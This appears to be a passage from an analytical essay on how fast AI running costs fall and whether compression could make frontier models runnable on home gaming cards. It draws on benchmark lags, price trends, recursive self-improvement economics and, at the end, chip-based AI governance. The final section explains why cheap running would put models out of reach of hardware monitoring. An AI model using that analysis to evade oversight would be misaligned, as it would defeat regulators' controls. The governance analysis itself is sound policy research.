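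Developers of chess programs and solvers could also score every change exactly. The Stockfish team can play tens of thousands of games to check whether a new version is a few points stronger. No comparable test exists for general competence, so a change that makes an AI cheaper to run might damage an ability that nobody thought to check.

These experiments also measure computation, but the main obstacle to running a large network at home is memory. Hippke kept Stockfish's memory constant while reducing its speed, and Fichte and colleagues gave old and new solvers the same 512 MB. Searching a thousandth as many positions would not help fit a trillion parameters onto a 32 GB graphics card.

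## How fast do frontier abilities reach home computers today?

Language models allow a more direct measurement than chess does. Developers keep releasing models small enough to run on a gaming card, and these are tested on many of the same benchmarks as frontier models, the most capable of their day. Anyone can count the months between a frontier model reaching a score and a home-sized model matching it. The small model may work quite differently from the large one, so this count applies to the loose reading of "equivalent".

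### Six to twelve months behind

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, made this count in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025). Its researchers first worked out the largest model that one gaming card can hold. At 4 bits per weight, plus a little for the scaling factors, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.6 GiB (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte). They allowed another 6.6 GiB for the working memory of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB for other software. The total just fits on an RTX 4090. On the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost under $2,500, the limit is about 40 billion parameters.

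They then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open-weight models within these limits and another through those of the best models of any size. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
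| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch's data include an example of why the lag on LM Arena is longer. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Ten months later, Phi 3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 33 per cent. But GPT-4 was still 74 points ahead on LM Arena, which uses chess-style Elo ratings, so users would choose its answer about 60 per cent of the time. The first home-sized model in the data to pass it there was Google's Gemma 2 27B, in June 2024. The gap on LM Arena has been narrowing, with home-sized models gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80.

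Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Epoch also estimates that 20,000-token answers, which reasoning models can average, would need about 15 GiB of working memory. That would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can run from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the institute's work up to the end of October 2026, contains no newer edition of the study. Epoch's other data allow a rough check using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026, has an ECI of 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 in March 2025. The lag by this measure is about 11 months, although the small model's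 score is uncertain by several points.

### The best home-sized models in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis keeps an updated ranking, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. In November 2026, the top two models were Nanbeige4.3-33B, with 306 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with 303. More results are available for the Alibaba model, which came out on 14 August 2026 according to the company's *Qwen3.8 27B (Low) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

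By Epoch's formula, Qwen3.8 27B takes up 14.6 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on an RTX 4090, a card from 2022. It also needs unusually little working memory. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model team, only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a record that grows with the conversation. Each of those layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, so at 8 bits per number the 16 layers together store about 33 KB per token. Epoch allows for 26 times as much. A conversation of 262,144 tokens, the longest the model handles without modification, would take 8.6 GB, and a 32 GB card could hold both that and the model.

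Qwen's own tests compare the model with its predecessor of the same size and with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Test | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (computer tasks by text command) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole software projects) | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competition programming) | 83.9 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
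| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| HLE (expert questions from many fields) | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |

Six months after Opus 4.6, a model that runs on one gaming card came close to it on most of these tests but was well behind on HLE. The lead on CoWorkBench is less convincing because Qwen made the test. Qwen also reports a lead on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, but it corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models and used the published score for Opus. On GPQA Diamond, even the one-card model's predecessor beat 87, the best score in Epoch's August 2025 data, so the lag on that test is probably still about a year or less.

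Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, calls the model "truly astonishing" because it scored within a point of two much larger open-weight models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, 28 times as many as the Qwen model, and the August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion, 63 times as many. The difference in computation per token is much smaller, because Qwen3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, while the two larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few per cent of theirs.

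Frontier models scored higher on the same index. In August, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 57 and Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, at 60. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the index didn't change between July and August, the home-sized model was about 11 points behind Fable 5, which is as much as Alibaba's largest model gained in one generation.

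The index has since become much harder. On version 5.0.2, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 20, with a median of 11 for comparable models. Every model now faces harder tasks, so the fall from 52 to 20 doesn't mean that this one got worse or that the gap widened. But it does show that a home-sized model can seem close to mastering one set of tests and still be far from mastering the next.

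### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University, measures the same trend by model size instead of dates. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where the effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform as well. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

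The researchers estimated the density of 29 open-weight base models, which are networks that developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. They fitted the highest densities to

ln ρ = At + B,

where ρ is the density, t is the release date, and A and B are constants. The density doubles every ln 2/A, which came to about 3.3 months, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts. That is a twelvefold increase in a year. At that rate, the sixteenfold reduction that a trillion-parameter network needs would take four doublings, or about 13 months, which is near the top of Epoch's range.

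The Tsinghua researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so they used popular benchmarks. If developers tune small models to those benchmarks, the measured density rises faster than the models improve.

A more specific criticism is that the law fails for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If the number of parameters needed for a given score halved every 3.5 months, the rate used in that paper, scores at a fixed model size should also have risen by about 15 points a year. They rose by 1.6 points a year, too little to distinguish from zero. Even if that gain is real, models of a given size would need more than nine years at this rate to match the scores of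 today's models ten times as large.

The same paper accepts that density has risen on reasoning tests. Home-sized models have therefore been catching up in skills while falling short in knowledge, as expected if each parameter can store only a few bits of factual information. Limited knowledge may also explain part of Qwen3.8 27B's deficit on HLE, which requires specialist knowledge from many fields as well as reasoning.

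### Open models that need a server

Estimates of the lag that are shorter than Epoch's six to twelve months usually cover open-weight models of any size, including those too large for home computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January, compared with three months in its previous study. GLM-5.2 would take up about 400 GB at 4 bits per weight, as much memory as 13 of the best gaming cards have together, and V4-Pro needs about twice that.

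The four-month estimate is also generous to open models. For each day, Epoch's researchers found the latest frontier model that the best open model had plausibly matched. They recalculated the scores from many random samples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. When they required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 ECI points supports the longer figure, since the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

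In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar lags in cyber attack skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and several simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. The best-known simulation requires 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

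This suggests open models are further behind on long tasks, although AISI considers the evidence from the simulations weaker because it has fewer of them. In 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months. It doesn't claim the narrower gap will last, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index.

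Public tests may generally overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that the public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may come from software errors at the outside companies that people with private tests often use to run open models.

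These lags don't measure how long the same ability takes to reach a home computer. The two delays were closer in 2024, when Llama 3 70B was a leading open model. At 4 bits it takes up about 38 GB, only slightly more memory than one gaming card has.

### Where the gains came from

Better home hardware accounts for little of the progress. The move from 24 GB cards to 32 GB ones raised Epoch's limit on model size from 28 to 40 billion parameters, a factor of 1.4. By the densing law, software improvements provide an equivalent gain in less than two months.

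*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro in May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop had 128 GB of memory on both dates, but the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which means little, since a model that scores 20 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. The improvement is still large, and none of it came from extra memory.

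Epoch assumed 4-bit weights for the whole period, so improvements in quantisation contributed nothing to its trend. The laptop result does depend on quantisation, because V4-Flash, the model that scored 47 points, fits only with many of its weights rounded to 2 bits. Artificial Analysis usually tests models through hosting companies, so it probably scored the original, and the 2-bit copy may be worse.

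Most of the progress came from training. The clearest evidence is how much GPQA Diamond scores have risen among models of roughly the same size.

| Released | Model | Parameters (billions) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B | 33 | 47 |
| January 2025 | The same, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 33 | 62 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 32B | 33 | 66.8 |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 | 74 |
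| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 89.2 |

The first four scores come from Epoch AI's data and the last from Qwen. Epoch notes that developers' own scores tend to be slightly high. In the second row, distillation added 15 points in four months without changing the network's size or design. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point did nearly as well, with QwQ-32B reaching 59 in March 2025.

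The causes of the latest improvement are harder to separate. Qwen3.8 27B scored only 1.4 points higher than Qwen3.6 27B on GPQA Diamond, but its score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 13.3 to 42.2. The two models have the same number of parameters, so nearly all of that gain must come from different training or more computation per answer. Developers mix distillation, reinforcement learning and new data in the same training process, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

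Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times the ratio recommended by Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. Training a small model past that ratio costs more than training a larger model of the same ability, but the small model is cheaper to run. Part of the fall in running costs has therefore come from spending more on training.

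Conversion has contributed nothing so far, since all the home-sized models in these comparisons are neural networks and none is a circuit or program extracted from a larger one. On the strict reading, only distillation supports step 4 here, because it at least uses the finished large network. On the loose reading, the support is much stronger, because frontier skills have repeatedly appeared by the following year in a model that runs on one graphics card.

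### Why price trends disagree

Most people pay for AI through hosted services, so prices are another measure of running costs. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, an average of at least 3.3-fold a year. It fell faster for some tasks than for others.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, measures the price of running a whole benchmark, because a price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses. It found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, whose prices stay nearer to cost because any company can host them,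 and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left an improvement of about threefold a year.

Threefold is far below the densing law's twelvefold. Part of the reason may be that the densing law is based on parameter counts, not on how much a model writes. A small model that matches a large one's score by reasoning three times as long saves memory, but it saves less money. Both figures are also different from Epoch AI's estimate that developers need about six times less computation each year to *train* a model to a given level. A commenter on the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that training computation used to be a good guide to overall cost, but has become less so with reasoning models.

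A user who always wants the newest model can pay more every year, even while last year's ability gets much cheaper. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba's largest model cost $1.13 per benchmark task, compared with $0.54 for the previous version. Its price per token was low, but it generated more tokens than its rivals. It also scored 11 points higher than the previous version, so the increase doesn't contradict the MIT result, which compares prices at equal scores.

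Prices also differ widely for reasons other than running cost. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 both scored 57, but they cost $2.03 and $0.40 per task. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens in a simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro is twice as large. Qwen3.8 27B costs $3.00 per million output tokens, while the median for open models of similar size is $0.32. Chips can't account for a ninefold difference between models of similar size. Some companies may be charging what customers will pay and others may be selling below cost, but an outsider can't tell which from a price list.

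A home user pays for the graphics card and electricity. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second from memory, so it could generate at most 68 tokens a second with Qwen3.8 27B. At 60 tokens a second and 450 watts, generating a million tokens would take 4.6 hours and use 2.1 kilowatt-hours, or about 21 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is a fourteenth of the hosted price, but it leaves out the price of the card and the computation needed to process the user's text.

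### Longer answers

Reasoning offsets part of the gain from better models because it makes answers longer. Epoch found that average answer length was growing 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. If the price per token fell by only 3.3-fold a year, a typical reasoning model's answer would cost about 50 per cent more each year.

Qwen3.8 27B lets users choose how much it reasons, so Artificial Analysis could test the same parameters at several settings.

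| Reasoning | Score on index version 5.0.2 | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 13.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Extra high | 20 | 28.8 |

Full reasoning doubles the score and slightly more than doubles the time. The low setting gets more than half of that gain for an extra 6.4 minutes, so the last few points take a lot of added time. Qwen3.8 27B, the leading small model, is also slow for its class. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, it scored 303 and took 35.5 minutes per task, while Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer scored 267 and took 4.8.

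These times come from hosted models that generate about as many tokens a second as an RTX 4090 could. A home user would wait longer if their computer processed input slowly. In the tests of Qwen3.8 27B, the model processed 9.87 billion input tokens and generated 128 million, or 77 input tokens for each one generated. Most of the input is presumably the same conversation, which the software sends again at every step. A PC can avoid most of that processing by keeping its working memory between steps, if the memory is large enough.

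PC memory has also become more expensive. Lemieux and Overton reported a fivefold price rise, which makes it harder to run models such as V4-Flash by adding 128 GB to an ordinary PC. People who already own a suitable card aren't affected, but they are limited to models of roughly 30 to 40 billion parameters.

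## Would the fall in running cost be sudden?

The cost of running AI already falls so quickly that a very large drop need not be sudden. *The Price of Progress*, a paper by MIT researchers, found that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the price will fall to a hundredth of today's level in two to three years without any striking discovery. Step 6 of the hardware overhang argument requires a fall much faster than this trend.

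### Measuring suddenness

One way to measure suddenness is to count how many years of ordinary progress arrive at once. If a discovery cuts the cost by a factor S, and the existing trend cuts it by a factor r each year, the discovery is worth

years = ln S / ln r.

A hundredfold fall in running cost would take ln 100/ln 10 = 2 years if the cost falls tenfold a year, or ln 100/ln 5 ≈ 2.9 years if it falls fivefold a year.

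| Saving in one step | Trend of 3× a year | Trend of 5× a year | Trend of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

The threefold trend is the MIT researchers' estimate for better algorithms alone. It is the fairest comparison for step 5, where people already own the hardware and only the software can change. With a sixteenfold saving, a trillion-parameter network stored at 4 bits per parameter would fit on the best gaming card.

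The time a saving takes to arrive also matters. If developers took a year of work to cut running costs a hundredfold, the existing trend would have cut them by a factor of 5 to 10 in that year anyway, so developers would end the year only one to two years ahead of the trend.

### Where a jump could happen

A discovery could cut one company's running costs without anyone outside noticing. The company might keep its prices the same and take the savings as profit, or use the freed-up chips for research.

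Running costs could also fall suddenly for the public while falling steadily for the developer. Suppose a developer cuts the running cost of its private models tenfold a year for two years, and then releases the latest model's parameters or has them stolen. Outsiders' running costs would fall a hundredfold in a day.

Something similar happened on a small scale in 2023. Meta offered its first Llama models only to approved researchers, but in early March someone posted the weights online. About a week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest model on a laptop by rounding its weights to 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for the weights by a factor of four, which is less than a year's progress on the fivefold trend. But people without a server went from not having the model at all to running it at home.

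Access can also change abruptly when a network becomes small enough to fit in a card's memory. A 36 GB network doesn't fit on a 32 GB card but a 30 GB one does, so shrinking a network by a sixth can let everyone who owns that card run it.

The number of copies can jump too. If a company with a fixed stock of chips cut both the computation and the memory that each copy needs by a factor of 100, it could run 100 times as many copies at once. The training cluster that could generate 350,000 streams of text could then generate 35 million. But a discovery that multiplies the copies in a data centre may do little for home users if it saves arithmetic but not memory, as a mixture-of-experts design does. Shrinking the weights helps home users a lot, but it adds few copies in a data centre if the copies share one set of weights and their private working memory takes up most of the chips' memory.

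### The case for a jump

Improvements in training reach users one model at a time, because developers have to train a new network to use them. A general method for rewriting finished networks would work on every existing model, including the open-weight ones on people's drives. Nobody has such a method for large models. If someone published one, people could apply it as soon as they downloaded it and run the results on machines they already owned.

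This is a good reason to expect a discovery to spread quickly, but it doesn't affect how likely the discovery is. To argue that a discovery is likely, supporters of a jump rely mostly on the idea that AI will do the search. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, one participant imagined a company whose AI researchers match its technical staff and are varied enough to cover the whole team's skills. They would mostly adjust and recombine existing networks, so each round of improvement would be short.

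Another commenter broadly agreed, expecting software alone to yield a tenfold to thousandfold gain before progress had to wait for new hardware, with roughly a hundredfold gain over 6 to 12 months. That would put developers one to two and a half years ahead of the fivefold and tenfold trends.

The same commenter expected the first few rounds to take a few months each and to gain less than a factor of two. A hundredfold gain takes nearly seven doublings, so the later rounds would have to be much faster or much more productive than the early ones. The hundredfold figure also refers to the AI's capability, and a more capable system isn't necessarily cheaper to run.

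### What AI has done for AI code

AI systems already improve the software that trains and runs them. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found a better rule for assigning jobs in data centres, also improved the code that trains Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

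Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a far larger gain on a test. The company gives each new model code that trains a small network and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

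Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between the models and the human is still informative because they all started from the same code. Within a year, AI went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it.

Speeding up a given program is a different task from finding a simpler form of a model. A chip that spends 98 per cent of its time waiting for data can run a program 50 times faster if a programmer keeps it busy. It still does the same multiplications, and the gain stops when the chip reaches full speed. Finding a simpler form of a model means finding a different calculation that works just as well with far fewer parameters or operations.

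The results are also easier to check for training code than for a simplified language model. Tests show whether the code works, and timing it shows how much faster it runs. An AI that tries thousands of ideas needs a quick, reliable score for each one, and no such score exists for a language model's general competence.

Speeding up one part of a system also tends to speed up the whole by less. If the code that became 52 times faster accounted for half of a job's running time, the whole job would run only about twice as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it explains why AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent gain on one part of Gemini produced an overall gain of only 1 per cent.

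METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has estimated the cost of this kind of work using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If each improvement removed 1 per cent of the remaining time and the cost per improvement stayed constant, halving the time would cost about $170,000 and a hundredfold cut about $1.1 million. AI companies would readily pay that, but the cost per improvement almost certainly rises as people use up the easier ones.

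METR proposes measuring AI systems by their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become better value than AI. The study covers AI working alone, but researchers usually use AI as a tool, as the technology news site The Decoder points out. Researchers using AI could be better value than either alone.

### The case against a jump

Companies that sell access to AI pay for the computation behind every answer, so they have a strong reason to adopt each saving as soon as they find it. They have already adopted quantisation, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. A sudden hundredfold saving would have to come from something that thousands of engineers had looked for and missed.

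In the past, savings have come in stages. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how often frontier companies reduce the computation needed for a given result. They frequently find small gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes medium gains of about 2 times, and occasionally very large gains of about 10 times. A hundredfold saving would take about 25 small gains, seven medium ones or two very large ones. Amodei was describing training, so his figures are only a rough guide to running costs, but they suggest that a hundredfold gain in one step would be far outside normal experience.

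Developers also have to show that a method works at scale. Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago tested several well-known improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Three methods, which help networks of any size, together cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer design cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but offers little benefit in very small networks, so researchers who tested it only on those might have abandoned it.

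Multi-query attention lowers running cost by reducing the memory a model needs for the text it has already handled. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which weren't short of memory, so its value became clear only as models grew. The value of such a technique can therefore go unnoticed for years, until somebody tries it on a large enough model.

Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace even though fewer developers can afford to work at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment now takes dozens or hundreds of accelerators, more than most independent researchers can get.

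The need for scale is a weaker objection to compression or conversion than to new designs. A developer has to train a new design to test it, whereas a researcher can test a way of simplifying a finished network with a copy of the network and a machine that can run it. Large networks are available for this, since several open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. However, a method that works only after heavy retraining would also be expensive to test.

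AI systems face the same difficulty as people here. Anthropic gave a group of its AI agents the open AI safety problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

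In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell gives a more general reason to doubt a sudden fall in running cost. Engineers in a young field can improve one thing without making anything else worse, but they run out of such improvements as the field matures. Cannell's example is video games, where programmers needed only a few years to find out what each new generation of hardware could do. He thinks no one will ever run a modern game engine on a graphics card from 2000. He argues that a sudden efficiency gain of several orders of magnitude would require a radically different design that both evolution and human researchers have missed, and that this design would still have to be fully general and run well on hardware built for today's networks.

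Cannell's programmers reached the limits of their hardware quickly, but chess programs on a given PC kept improving for well over a decade after the hardware appeared. Those gains were also gradual, so chess supports Cannell's doubt about a sudden jump but undermines his view that little room for improvement remains. He admits he has found potential for "perhaps a few" factors of ten himself, but believes developers will need much of it just to reach powerful AGI.

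Developers may also use efficiency gains to improve their models instead of passing the savings on. Amodei observed that companies put gains in training efficiency entirely into smarter models, and they have used gains in running efficiency for longer reasoning. But anyone with the parameters of last year's model can apply a new method to it and run it at lower cost.

### How much room is left

Running costs could suddenly fall by several factors of ten only if software is still very far from its limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, estimates that better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10¹², possibly more.

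1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If training GPT-6 took 10²⁹ FLOP, and each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, then training could become 10⁵ times more efficient before it matched a human.
2. The brain isn't the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to build the brain out of cells. Forethought allows another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for this.

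Together these give a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with 10¹² in the middle. The first part is based on a guess about the size of a future model, and the second on a judgement about how much better than a brain any system could be. Cannell thinks evolution has already explored most of the useful designs, and so would reject most of the second part.

The estimate also concerns training, whose cost depends on both the size of the network and the amount of text it is trained on. If developers learned to train the same network on a millionth as much text, the cost of running it would not change. If they instead shrank the network and the text by the same factor, and training became 10¹² times cheaper as a result, running the network would become about 10⁶ times cheaper.

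Even a millionfold gain would be far more than the overhang argument needs. But a distant limit doesn't mean progress will be fast. At a steady tenfold a year, software would take 12 years to improve by a factor of 10¹², and at threefold a year, about 25. Forethought itself notes that progress could slow long before reaching any physical limit.

### Would the gains feed on themselves?

Steady progress could turn into a jump if each gain made the next one easier. Lower running costs could have this effect, because a company that can run AI researchers at a hundredth of the cost can run 100 times as many on the same chips.

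Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, that happens when

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of ability) × (extra ability from better algorithms) > 1.

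They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by the same factor. Each point therefore has to add about 15 per cent to research effort, since 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15.

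The best available evidence falls short of that. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that gave engineers no clear benefit. That comes to 9 per cent a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

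The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. They expect the gain per point to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

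In their model, the value of AI research labour depends on how able the AI is and how many copies a company can run. On their figures, running 100 times as many copies adds as much research labour as raising ability by 15 to 31 points, or one to two years of frontier progress at the recent rate. They consider the data behind this comparison out of date. The extra copies would also need chips to test their ideas, and making AI researchers cheaper to run would not make those experiments cheaper. By one estimate the paper cites, experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

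*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a similar standard for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly improves AI. Each system in a series has to help produce a successor that can make the next improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A single hundredfold saving wouldn't meet this standard if the next saving were just as hard to find. According to the paper, progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if enough researchers work in parallel and share their results.

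A sudden fall in running cost doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, however. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. They expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, such as in the software that runs finished models. Running costs could therefore drop quickly while the rest of AI research carried on as before. Such a spurt would end as that software approached its maximum efficiency. For instance, if a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast.

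In a 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which rises with more chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The clearest sign of a coming sudden fall in running cost would be a method that made several existing large models at least ten times cheaper to run, without retraining them or lowering their scores on private tests in many subjects. A tenfold saving equals only one to two years of progress, but a method that worked on several unrelated models would probably work on the rest. A faster training program or a better score from one small model would be much weaker evidence.

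The case against a jump would be stronger if AI systems took over most efficiency research and the price of reaching a given test score still fell only 5- to 10-fold a year. The most useful evidence on the feedback loop would come from a trial in which a company gave two successive models to otherwise similar research teams, one model per team, and compared the teams' output. A difference in output of well over 15 per cent per point of model ability would suggest that progress could keep accelerating by itself, while a difference of 2 or 3 per cent would suggest that it still depends on more people and chips.

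## What would cheap running change for the control of AI?

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on hardware because governments can count chips but not copies of a program. A large fall in the cost of running AI would weaken some of these proposals much more than others.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Chips are a convenient point of control, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), because training an advanced model takes many of them, large numbers are detectable, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three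 firms dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and their paper is a draft treaty. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The treaty would still require owners to place any group of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the treaty allows for training a model.

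That limit would make secret training slow, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running a finished model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, and a trillion-parameter network at 4 bits fits on seven of them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the more general point that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run.

Running a model is therefore already hard to police. If the same network shrank sixteenfold, the hardware it needs would cost less than $2,500 instead of about $220,000. No inspector could visit every owner of an RTX 4090. Steven Byrnes mentions in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 of these cards by January 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs.

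### What the EU's AI Act counts

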